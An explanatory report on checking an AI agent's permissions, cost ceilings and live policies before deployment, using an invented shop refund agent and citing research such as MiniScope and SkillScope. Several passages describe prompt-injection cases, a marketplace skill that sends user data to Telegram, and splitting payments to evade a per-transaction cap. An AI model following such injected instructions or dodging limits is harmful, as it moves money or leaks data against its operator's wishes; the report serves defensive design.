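# Checking an AI agent's permissions, cost ceiling and policies before deployment

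## What is checked before an agent is released

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions through tools. A tool is a function or service the model can call, such as a database query or a payment. Before releasing an agent onto real systems, the operator (the organisation that sets up the agent and answers for it) can check that the agent's permissions are no wider than its task needs, that its spending will stop at a fixed amount, and that the rules written for it take effect where it will run. Ordinary software raises the same concerns, but they are harder to settle for agents because nobody can read an agent's code and list the actions it will take.

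### How an agent works

The rest of this report uses one invented example, a shop's customer-refund agent. The agent reads orders, may issue refunds under $500, and may cost at most $20 a day to run.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The program that hosts the agent sends this message to a language model, along with the operator's written instructions (the prompt) and a description of each tool. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the order database itself. Instead, it writes a structured request to look up the order number. The host program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then requests, say, a refund of $38. The host program carries that out too, and on the third turn the model writes a reply to the customer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes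 agents in the same terms, as models "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In its example, a user asks for a summary of what recent emails mention about an event, and that one request leads the agent to run a search, retrieve messages and write to a file.

The payment service receives a request together with a credential, which is the key, token or account that proves the agent's right to use a system. If the credential covers the request, the service transfers the money without checking whether the kettle was really broken.

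So each turn of the loop can cost money and change something. The model provider charges for each call to the model, and the tool call may alter a record or move money. Portkey's *AI Agent governance* describes how one session may chain dozens of model calls, none of which looks expensive, so that the money is already overspent by the time the run ends. Portkey sells a gateway that meters such calls, so it has an interest in making this point, but the arithmetic is sound. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information. By that definition, looking up the kettle order needs permission just as the refund does, though the stakes are much lower.

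### Three questions

An agent's permission scope is the set of actions the operator allows, on which resources and within what limits. The refund agent's scope is to read orders and refund them below $500. Its effective permissions are everything its credentials and connections let it do. If a developer gave it the finance team's payment key, it can refund $5,000 even though that exceeds its scope. Khandelwal notes that tool integrations accumulate and permissions expand during development, and says the release gate should compare what the agent can actually do at deployment with what the organisation approved at design.

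Malandrino (2026) argues in *Production Checklist for Tool-Using AI Agents in Enterprise Apps* that excess permissions, a common problem in any system, are more serious for an AI agent because it may use them by mistake. An employee with too many permissions has to decide to abuse them, or fall victim to someone who will.

An agent's effective permissions also include indirect ones, which are easy to miss. The first section of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the example of a user called O'Hara. To determine whether O'Hara could ever reach a certain file, one must check whether he has access to it, whether he can change the list of who has access, and whether he can change who may change that list. Similarly, a refund agent with a $500 limit can refund $600 if it can edit the file that holds the limit.

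The check before release should confirm that the agent has a hard cost ceiling, an amount at which some component refuses further spending on running it. Narrow permissions don't provide this ceiling, because an agent that can only read orders can still read the same order all night, and each read adds to the bill.

Before release, the operator checks which policies are in force in the target environment, meaning the accounts, network and services in which the agent will operate. A well-written policy that worked in testing may have no effect there, perhaps because nobody attached it to the production account or because it is in log-only mode, which records violations but doesn't block them. Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* recommends that organisations begin with auditing and add restrictions gradually. This is a reasonable way to learn how agents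 behave, but an operator who forgets to add the restrictions will have a set of rules but no live policy, meaning one that blocks the actions it forbids.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions depend on the task, and that an agent's task may arrive only when a user types it. This makes it harder to check permissions before release. In their example, a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, needs write access to a single comment box and to nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. A check before release can therefore set only an outer limit for an agent that accepts any request. The check can be much more specific for the refund agent, because it has one job, which its operator knows in advance.

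### Declared settings and enforcement points

A declared setting is a limit or rule written in a file, a prompt or a console, whether or not anything enforces it. An enforcement point is a component outside the agent that can refuse an action before it happens. The shop's $20 budget shows the difference, because it can be set up in at least three ways, all of which people call a limit.

An operator can write a spending limit in the prompt, such as no more than $20 a day. The model may well comply, but nothing stops it if it doesn't, and it may not be able to comply because it has no running total of its own costs unless someone supplies one. In Ask Patrick, a small practitioner's guide, each agent has an identity file that sets a maximum of $0.50 per loop and $5.00 per day. The guide calls this a "Hard Cap", but then explains that the cap "isn't enforced programmatically" and that the agent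 is expected to reason about it. The same guide also puts an iteration limit and a $2.00 cost ceiling in the script that runs the loop.

The operator can instead set an alert threshold, so that someone gets an email when spending reaches $20 but the agent can keep spending. If the email arrives at two in the morning, the spending may continue until somebody wakes up. Microsoft recommends real-time alerts as spending approaches the budget and says they prevent overruns, but they do so only if someone reads them and acts in time.

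The remaining way is to route every model call through a component that keeps a running total and refuses further calls once the total reaches $20. Malandrino wants all limits to work like this, with cost caps in the proxy that handles model calls, rate limits in the gateway, and no limits where the agent can change them. The agent then encounters its limit as a refused call (the web's status code 429, "too many requests") rather than as a setting in a configuration file. He also holds that the agent shouldn't have access to its quota at all, which is stricter than the argument requires. A budget in the prompt may lead an agent to finish sooner and does no harm alongside an enforced ceiling, but it isn't evidence that a ceiling exists.

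Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model to respect a limit is not enough, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. If a guard correctly denies access 99% of the time (their figure is an illustration, not a measurement), an attacker can look for the other 1%. Surapani and colleagues pose a related question for operators, which is whether the authorization of any operation depends on the model's output being truthful about its intent. They believe that most deployments have no good answer yet, though they base this on a literature review, not a survey of deployments. The shop has no good answer either if its refund agent's $500 limit exists only in the prompt.

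Where a rule is enforced also matters. A check in the host program stops a $600 refund that the model requests through that program. The check never runs if the agent reaches the payment service by another route, perhaps through a second tool that has the same key. As Surapani and colleagues note, only a check at the service itself is certain to refuse a call that bypasses the host program.

### A transaction limit and a cost ceiling

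The refund agent has two largely unrelated dollar limits. The $500 figure is a transaction limit, which caps the money an agent may move for its user. Surapani and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent with a transaction limit of $1,500 for a flight to Tokyo, so it can pay a fare of $847. In Malandrino's table of permissions, refunds under €50 are automatic and those of €50 or more go to a human. The $20 figure is the cost ceiling, which limits what the shop pays to run the agent.

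Each limit controls only one kind of spending. Forty refunds of $499 in a day total $19,960, while the model calls behind them might cost a few dollars. An agent stuck in a loop over one confusing order can use up its $20 without refunding anything. The limits also belong in different places, the refund limit at the payment service and the running-cost limit wherever the model calls pass. An operator who hears that "the agent has a spending limit" has to ask which kind of spending it covers.

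An agent can also get around a transaction limit by splitting a payment. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent with a cap of $1,000 per transaction that receives a request to pay $5,000. It makes five transfers of $1,000, and every one passes. The refund agent could likewise settle a $1,200 claim as three refunds of $400, because the shop in the example has not limited the total per order or per day.

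### Three principles from 1975

The reasoning behind these checks is about fifty years old. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* lists eight design principles, three of which matter most here.

- **Least privilege.** Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** The system refuses access unless some rule permits it, so that anything the designers overlooked stays closed.
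- **Complete mediation.** The system checks every access to every object for authority. If it remembers the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when the authority changes.

Least privilege means that the refund agent does not get the finance team's key. Under fail-safe defaults, it can use only the tools someone has listed, so nobody has to forbid the others. Complete mediation means that the fortieth refund of the day goes through the same check as the first.

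If the component that counts the day's spending breaks, the agent can either keep running without its spending being counted (the control fails open) or stop (it fails closed). DataRobot's *The first 30 days of agentic AI governance* recommends that authorization fail closed. The drawback of failing closed is that the refund service stops whenever the counter breaks.

The 1975 text also explains why ordinary testing doesn't reliably show whether controls work. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access usually causes a refusal, and someone complains. A mistake in a mechanism meant to block access tends to let it through, and normal use may never reveal this because normal users don't attempt forbidden actions. The refund agent could process a thousand kettle refunds correctly with no $500 limit in force anywhere. Checking the limit requires a refusal test, which is a harmless attempt at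 a forbidden action. For example, a tester could request a $500 refund on a dummy order and see whether the payment service rejects it.

Agents can make one of these principles, complete mediation, harder to apply. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that it needs an interface at which the action is recognisable. Some agents work by clicking on a screen, and a rule about refunds can't be applied to individual clicks. The check has to happen later, when the click has become a request to refund a certain amount on a certain order.

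### What lies outside the check

An agent can pass all three checks and still do its job badly. It may misread an order and refund $450 to the wrong customer while staying within its permissions, cost ceiling and policies. The payment service will report success. Malandrino argues that, for web services generally, a success code no longer means the action was correct once the caller is an agent. The checks also do not establish that the agent is honest about what it has done.

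It also leaves open whether someone can manipulate the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as the text of a complaint, and the model follows them as though they came from the operator. Permissions don't prevent this, but they limit what the attacker can get. In this case each refund must be less than $500, but the total has no cap, so the limit offers only modest protection. Surapani and colleagues divide the work between authorization, which bounds what an agent may do, and alignment, which concerns what it will try to do. They add that neither field's literature currently specifies which guarantees it can assume the other provides.

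### Checklists, and the lack of a standard

The three questions appear together in practitioners' advice. Malandrino's launch checklist includes permissions for each action, cost caps outside the agent, and validation at every call as well as at deployment. Microsoft covers least privilege, consistent policy enforcement and cost tracking on one page, but for cost it recommends alerts and no cutoff. Portkey similarly groups access, cost and policy enforcement. The views of one experienced engineer and two vendors are some evidence of what people who run agents worry about, but they don't show that the combination works.

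None of them is a standard. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the relevant documents as they stood on 16 August 2026 and found no single standard, or interoperable combination of standards, that covers even agent authorization as a whole. Their own pre-deployment checklist has eight questions, none of them about running cost. The operator must answer each with a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result rather than an assurance, a rule that would suit a cost ceiling just as well.

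## How to work out the permissions an agent needs

The permission check compares the permissions the task requires with the agent's effective permissions. Each permission covers one operation on one resource, such as refunding a particular order. Ordinary testing usually reveals missing permissions but seldom reveals excess ones, which the operator has to remove or justify.

The refund agent's R contains only three permissions: to read the order a customer is asking about, to refund that order for less than $500, and to send a reply. The finance team's payment key would add large refunds to E, and might also add payments to suppliers or changes to the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The agent's tool list has three entries and shows none of these extra permissions.

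### Reading effective permissions from the credentials

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) count whatever an agent can do through a tool server it can reach as part of its effective permissions. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to agents, and it often holds its own credentials. The tool list is a poor guide to these permissions because it records what a developer meant the agent to request, while the service receiving the request checks only the credential.

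So the operator has to start by listing every credential (key, token or account) that the host program and the tool servers hold. The operator then looks up what each one allows at the service that accepts it, and adds whatever the agent could reach indirectly. The agent is likely to have far more permissions than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged.

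Many online services issue credentials through OAuth, a protocol that lets a program act in a user's account without the user's password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, each of which lets it use a set of the service's operations, called methods. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the narrowest scopes that would support the connectors' tools. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read mail, but its scopes also allowed it to modify and delete mail. Those scopes opened 50 methods, while the narrowest sufficient scopes would have opened 32. For Google Calendar, the figures were 12 and 5. Six of the nine connectors, Claude's among them, requested broader scopes than their tools needed, and the excess was not visible from the tool list in any of the six cases.

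Scope names can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues point out that Outlook's Mail.Read looks like a subset of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't one. An operator therefore needs the service's own table of which methods each scope allows.

Sometimes an operator has to grant an agent more access than it needs because the service offers no narrower permission. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly selected apps and found, for example, that the teaching platform Canvas requests full access to a user's Google Drive but only reads files from it. The study attributes the excess to scopes that are too coarse for what apps need. The operator can record why the excess remains, or put its own component between the agent and the service to block requests the agent doesn't need to make.

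The comparison also goes out of date. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. They recommend approving the agent again whenever a tool is added or a tool's description changes.

### Five levels of scope

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege applies: the tools an agent can see, the individual invocation, the arguments of a call, the data it returns, and the authority the agent passes to sub-agents. A scope can be narrow at one level and unrestricted at another, so it is worth checking the refund agent at each one.

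The agent sees three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply. The shop's order system may offer dozens more, such as cancelling orders or editing addresses, but the agent needs none of them. Hiding a tool shrinks E only if the credential also loses the matching permission.

For a single invocation, the operator considers whether the current step needs the tool. A customer who asks when a parcel will arrive has given no reason for a refund, so the refund tool can stay disabled during that conversation. The shop could enable it only after a lookup returns an order that has been paid for and delivered. Ordinary code can check this condition without relying on the model's judgement.

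OAuth scopes don't restrict the arguments an agent passes. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as email.send doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task, and a scope for creating refunds likewise wouldn't specify the amount or the order number. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can attach such details to a single transaction. The refund agent needs three restrictions on its arguments: the amount stays below $500 and below what the customer paid, the order belongs to the customer who is writing, and the money goes back to the card that paid. The order restriction probably protects against an attacker more than the $500 cap does, because it blocks an injected instruction to refund somebody else's orders, whatever the amount.

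The data level limits what a permitted call returns. An order lookup can give the model the items, price and delivery date but leave out card details and the home address. The model can repeat anything it reads, and its reply goes to whoever wrote in.

The shop might add a sub-agent, a second agent to which the refund agent delegates the inspection of photographs of broken goods. The sub-agent needs access only to the photograph. If it runs on the refund agent's credential, it can also issue refunds, and an attacker could try to trigger one by hiding an instruction in the photograph. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that addresses this problem. CapScope sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent sees any tool output or any text from the code it will work on. Sub-agents then get narrower authority within that ceiling.

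Checking each agent separately can still miss risks. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that permissions which look harmless individually can become harmful when combined across agents, and that an agent able to approve another's access has power even if it has no access of its own. Suppose the refund agent can write notes on an order, and an accounting agent reads those notes and issues credits of any size. The refund agent's $500 limit then does little to limit the shop's losses. Parisel gives an illustrative example but no data from real deployments. A permissions review should still identify who or what acts on each thing the agent can write, since this takes little effort.

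### One GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues give an example in which the two sets are easy to count. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, which stores software projects in separate repositories, using a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools and access to that repository alone.

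Counting an agent's tools understates its excess permissions. If a user has 50 repositories, 40 tools make about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task uses two. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A fine-grained token that only allowed the agent to read the one repository would have prevented this.

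But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. The fine-grained token blocks both. A person can issue a new token by hand for each request, but few would keep doing so for long, so researchers have tried to derive the narrower scope automatically.

### MiniScope: deriving scopes from a plan

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, relies on the fact that services already publish which scopes grant access to which methods.

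1. From each service's documentation it obtains, for every scope s, the set O(s) of methods that s opens.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If O(s₁) is a subset of O(s₂), s₁ sits below s₂ and counts as the narrower scope.
3. The agent submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Each scope v has a variable x(v), equal to 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if not. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) · x(v), on condition that at least one selected scope opens each planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it opens.
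5. The user approves any scope the agent doesn't yet hold, for one use, for the session or permanently, or else refuses it.
6. A checker intercepts every call, compares it with the approved scopes, and only then attaches the real credential, which the agent never holds.

The solver is needed because choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy.

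Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. For comparison, they gave language models the same plans and tables and told them to choose the least-privilege scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models matched it in 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' errors granted more access than needed. GPT-5's choices allowed 1.03 to 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, depending on the type of request, and the worst result, from Qwen 3, was 2.19 times. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

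This test scored models against the solver's own answer, so the scores measure agreement with one definition of "smallest". The models also date from 2025. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) offers some further, second-hand support for the finding that models err in both directions. It cites a separate study in which frontier models left out permissions the work needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones.

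MiniScope computes the smallest scope for whatever plan it receives, but an attacker may have influenced that plan. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, an email contains the line "Delete this email after replying", the agent adds a deletion to its plan, and the user then sees a request for full access to Gmail. At that point, the defence depends on the user finding the request surprising and refusing it. MiniScope also doesn't prevent misuse within a scope. It could allow the refund agent to create refunds but not cancel orders. However, it wouldn't distinguish a $38 refund from a $5,000 one.

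### When there is no smallest scope

Comparing R with E assumes that a task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that this is often false. Xu defines a grant's footprint as all the operations it opens, and counts one grant as smaller than another only if its footprint lies wholly inside the other's. A grant is minimal if it suffices for the task and no smaller grant does. Using tables published by Microsoft and Google, Xu found two or more minimal grants, none inside another, for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph (the interface to Microsoft's office services) and 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these rates describe the permission systems, not how often a working agent runs into the problem.

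One of the examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Either of two scopes is enough. The bigquery scope opens 286 methods across 10 services, some of which can write, while cloud-platform.read-only opens 565 methods across 27 services, all for reading. Operators will prefer the read-only scope if they worry more about damaged data, or bigquery if they worry more about leaks. A solver that minimises the number of methods would pick bigquery, even though it can write. MiniScope's users can choose a different measure, such as one that gives write methods more weight, but then somebody has to decide how much more. Xu recommends that deployments show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This seems right for a check before release, and it adds only one line to the record, stating which minimal grant the operator chose and which risk it accepted.

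### SkillScope: removing an action to see whether the task needs it

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given, while *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the actions belong to the task. It studies skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. People often download them from public marketplaces. One real skill, deep-work, is presented as a tool that records a user's working sessions locally and charts them. Its instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect network settings and command history for transmission.

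SkillScope turns the skill's instructions and code into a graph whose nodes are actions, such as "send the report", and whose edges show which actions lead to or feed others. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated function and keeps the doubtful ones as candidates. SkillScope traces the paths that reach each candidate and writes user requests that should trigger them. It runs each request twice in a sealed environment, once normally and once with the candidate action removed. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. An action that was unauthorised or unnecessary counts as over-privileged for that request.

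The second run is a usable test of what belongs in R, because an action isn't required if removing it doesn't harm the task. The result also depends on the request. Sending the report to Telegram is excess if the user only wants to see a chart, but required if the user wants the chart sent there.

In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It also flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, nearly one in ten. If it wrongly flagged harmless marketplace skills at the same 6% rate, around 3,700 of those findings would be false, more than half. But Wu and colleagues checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that 94% were over-privileged, so harmless marketplace skills are presumably easier to clear than those in the labelled set.

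Surapani and colleagues describe three further systems that narrow permissions as the agent works. AgenTRIM reconstructs and verifies the tools' interfaces in advance, then filters which tools the agent may use at each step. PAuth derives a permission envelope for the task from pieces of the user's request. Progent checks every call against symbolic rules about tool names and arguments. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it tightens those rules automatically but loosens them only with approval.

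### Fixed permissions or permissions for each task

This is simplest when somebody can write down R before release. Nobody can do that for a general assistant, which is the main objection to a fixed scope. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, which do a fixed set of things. An app's developer can therefore pick its permissions from a list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. A general agent has no developer who can list its permissions this way and no code that shows which ones it needs, so any fixed scope will be too wide for most requests or will block some legitimate ones.

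Companies typically give an agent one static set of credentials covering every tool its role might need, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. But removing permissions can break legitimate tasks. When Wu and colleagues simply deleted the over-privileged actions from the skills they had analysed, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still ran to completion, because some requests needed actions that were excessive for others.

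The usual answer is for the operator to fix an outer boundary at release and for some mechanism to grant narrower permissions for each task within it. In the version by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent has a small baseline of authority and can temporarily borrow more, within limits its owner has set. A ceiling lists the combinations the agent must never hold. Borrowing uses up a privilege budget, which is separate from the cost of running the agent. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The amount used also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by the factor 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination it has already held in that session. For a combination of three properties, the factor is 1.5 after one and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third outright.

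Parkinson and colleagues' example of a forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. The refund agent has all three once it reads a complaint, looks up an order and issues a refund. Handing the refund to a sub-agent wouldn't help, since sub-agents inherit what the session has already held. A shop that adopted this ceiling would need a person or a fixed program to issue the money, which suggests how restrictive the stricter proposals are. Parkinson and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and haven't tested it.

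There is better evidence that permissions tied to the task can preserve legitimate work. When Wu and colleagues replaced deletion with guards, which allow an action only if the current request calls for it, all 249 legitimate tasks succeeded and instances of over-privileged action fell from 472 to 54. However, the guards are written into the skill's instructions and rely on the agent's model to apply them. As a result, 13 of 95 skills still misbehaved, in some cases because the model missed the condition among the surrounding text. Such a guard is therefore a declared setting. An operator can use SkillScope's analysis to learn what to forbid, but an enforcement point such as MiniScope's checker has to do the refusing.

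Granting permissions per task causes false refusals whenever the mechanism predicts too few permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a related problem when the user changes the task halfway. Clearing the agent's context and working out the permissions again is secure, but the agent then forgets what it has learned. The alternative is to adjust the permissions while untrusted text is still in the context, and they treat doing that safely as an open problem.

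Approval prompts are another burden. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that between 18% and 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real people seem to approve nearly everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users accepted 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. We can't tell from that figure whether users read sensible requests and agreed or clicked without reading, but either way it would be unwise to rely on the prompt to catch the rare bad request.

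Ambiguous requests may be the hardest to deal with, because better enforcement can't settle what the user meant. "Sort out this customer's problem" could justify a refund, a replacement or an apology. Surapani and colleagues note that dividing a request into permissions, as PAuth has to do, can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may produce a wider grant than the user intended. They also complain that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such mechanisms, and want tests to report false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

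The refund agent can avoid most of these drawbacks because only the arguments vary from case to case (customer, order and amount), and the payment service can check them against the order record. With a general assistant, the operator has to test the mechanism that narrows permissions within the outer boundary as a separate control, using both legitimate and forbidden requests.

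## How to bound the cost of a run in advance

Model providers charge by the token, which in this context is a piece of text about the length of a short word and has nothing to do with the tokens that serve as credentials. The text sent to the model is the input, and the text it writes is the output, which usually costs several times more per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost of an agent's task as one sum over its model calls and another over its tool calls:

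cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + Σ (price of each tool call)

When a customer's complaint arrives, the shop knows the prices but not how many calls there will be or how much the model will write in each. To bound the cost in advance, the shop has to replace each unknown with the largest value it will allow.

### Why a check after each call is not exact

The simplest gateway for enforcing the shop's $20 ceiling adds up only the cost of finished model calls. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) explains that this is inexact because nobody knows how many tokens a call will use until it ends. Some providers now report a running count while the model is writing, but they don't let a client reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit. The gateway therefore can't refuse the call that passes the ceiling, only the calls after it.

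Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement from hard enforcement. Soft enforcement relies on a budget stated in the prompt, and they cite earlier work that found models often exceed such a budget when it is tight. Under hard enforcement, a monitor outside the agent tracks the agent's usage after each action and halts it at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. They rate this as fully effective for limits on iterations, tool calls and elapsed time, but only approximate for cost. The monitor can count an iteration before it begins but can measure its cost only afterwards, so a run can still exceed its cost ceiling. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

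Approximate limits can still save a lot of money. Ye and Tan had a pair of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems under two sets of limits. The tighter set was a 50,000-token budget and at most three rounds, with regular reports of what remained. The looser set allowed up to six rounds and had no token budget. The agents used an average of 3,461 tokens under the tighter limits and 34,606 under the looser ones. They solved 37 and 42 problems respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Average use under the tighter limits was so far below 50,000 tokens that the budget can rarely have stopped a run. The saving probably came from the round limit or the reports, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it changed both at once.

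### Reserving the highest cost before the call

The amount by which spending passes a ceiling is the overshoot. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, describes how to prevent it by reservation, which means setting aside the most a call could cost before making it. That maximum can be calculated because the host program has already assembled the input, and because the request can include a limit on the length of the output:

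highest cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

The gateway then handles each call as follows.

1. It calculates the call's highest cost.
2. It adds this to the settled spending (the cost of finished calls) and the outstanding reservations (the amounts set aside for calls still running).
3. If the sum is within the ceiling, it records the reservation and sends the call. Otherwise it refuses, and the provider never receives the request.
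4. When the call ends, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost and releases the difference.

Suppose the refund agent's provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 40,000 input tokens and an output limit of 32,000 tokens costs $0.12 for input and at most $0.48 for output, or at most $0.60 in total. Late in the day, the agent has spent $19.80 of its $20 limit when eight customers write at the same time.

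A gateway that only adds up finished calls counts $19.80 at each check and admits all eight calls. If each call costs its maximum, together they add $4.80 and bring the day's total to $24.60. A gateway that reserves each call's maximum cost before admitting it refuses all eight, because any one of them could bring the total to $20.40, and spending stays at $19.80.

However, the gateway also refuses calls that would have stayed under the ceiling. A call with a typical reply of, say, 600 tokens costs about $0.13 and would have brought the total to $19.93. The shop can avoid some of these refusals by lowering the output limit. At 2,000 tokens, the highest possible cost of a call falls to $0.15, and the gateway admits one of the eight calls. If the limit is too low, though, the provider cuts off long replies and still charges for them.

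Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A version that adjusts its estimates as it goes lowered the median to 2.1. Having the provider count the input tokens first brought the ratio of reserved to actual cost close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

The gateway releases any excess reservation when a call ends. If settled spending is $18.50 and each call may cost $0.60, the gateway admits two calls and refuses a third. If those two calls end up costing $0.13 each, settled spending rises to $18.76 and there is room for two more. It therefore makes sense to queue a call that was refused only because of outstanding reservations, and to reject a call only when settled spending alone leaves no room for it.

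If the connection drops, the gateway may be unable to determine whether the provider ran the call. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime (software that hosts agents) that releases a reservation only when it can confirm that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount. It also keeps reservations in durable storage. A gateway that held them only in memory would lose them in a crash and, after restarting, admit calls that no longer fit under the ceiling.

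### When several agents read the same balance

When several sub-agents share a budget, they can all check the balance before any of them has recorded its spending, so every check passes even if their calls together exceed the budget. Programmers call this a race. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents sharing a budget of 60 units, each unit being a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent estimated that its call would cost 31 units and went ahead because that was less than 60. The calls actually cost 23 units each, for a total of 69, in all 30 trials.

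The same code stays within the budget if the sub-agents run one after another. The first call leaves 37 units and the second leaves 14, so the third sub-agent stops. A developer who tested the cap with one call at a time would conclude that it worked.

The usual remedy is a lock, which makes checking the balance and reserving the money a single step that no other sub-agent can interrupt. In Khan's example, the first sub-agent reserves 31 units. A second reservation would bring the total to 62, so the other two sub-agents have to stop. But a lock inside one program doesn't protect a budget that several programs share. If the shop runs two copies of its host program, both have to reserve from the same central record.

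The alternative is to divide the budget before the sub-agents start, so that none of them relies on a shared balance that it could read incorrectly. When Khan divided 60 units into three shares of 20, nothing ran because each call was estimated to cost 31. With 100 units, each share was 33, all three calls ran, and the total cost was again 69. Dividing the budget prevents overspending, but it can leave shares too small to use. Khan wrote this version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that copies a share or spends it after handing it on. An ordinary counter with a correct lock prevented overspending just as well, so the compiler is useful for catching the mistake when a developer forgets the lock.

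Ye and Tan require sub-agents' budgets to total no more than their parent's. They suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises, and returning unspent money to a common pool. *Concordat* (2026) describes a similar system, which subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. A sub-agent can't have unlimited use of anything that is limited for its parent. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $10 could give a sub-agent −$5 and end up with $15. The next version fixed this, but anyone testing such a system should try a negative allowance.

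### The most that one run can cost

Reservation stops spending at the ceiling, but the shop may also want to know beforehand how much handling a single complaint could cost. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to calculate the largest possible number of attempts from settings the operator writes down before the run.

In their design, a task consists of steps. At each step an agent makes an attempt, and a separate check that the agent can't alter accepts or rejects the result. Each step has a limit on attempts. If a step uses them all without success, the system may carry out a repair: it goes back to an earlier step and runs that step again, along with everything that depends on it, with fresh attempts for each. If R is the number of repairs allowed in the whole run, then

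total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the attempt limits of all steps)

The run consists of one first pass and at most R further passes, and no step can exceed its own limit within a pass.

Say the refund agent handles a complaint in three steps: finding the order, working out the refund and drafting the reply. A fixed program then issues the refund, so a repair can't pay the customer twice. With four attempts per step and R = 2, the worst case is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. If each attempt costs at most $0.50, handling the complaint costs at most $18.

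Bhardwaj and colleagues prove limits on attempts and elapsed time, not on money, so the $0.50 limit has to be enforced separately. The gateway can do this by applying the reservation rule within each attempt. With the lower output limit, three calls of up to $0.15 each fit into one attempt. Checking only between attempts would not be enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own system had checked its time limit this way, and that an attempt limited to 120 seconds had run for more than 300.

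R has to be a single limit on repairs for the whole run because a repair restores the budgets of the steps it reruns. If each step had its own repair limit, and a repair restored that too, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever. If repairs didn't restore these limits, they would eventually run out, but the worst case would depend on their sum. The system also has to count repairs from a stored log. If it kept the count in memory, every crash or restart would reset it.

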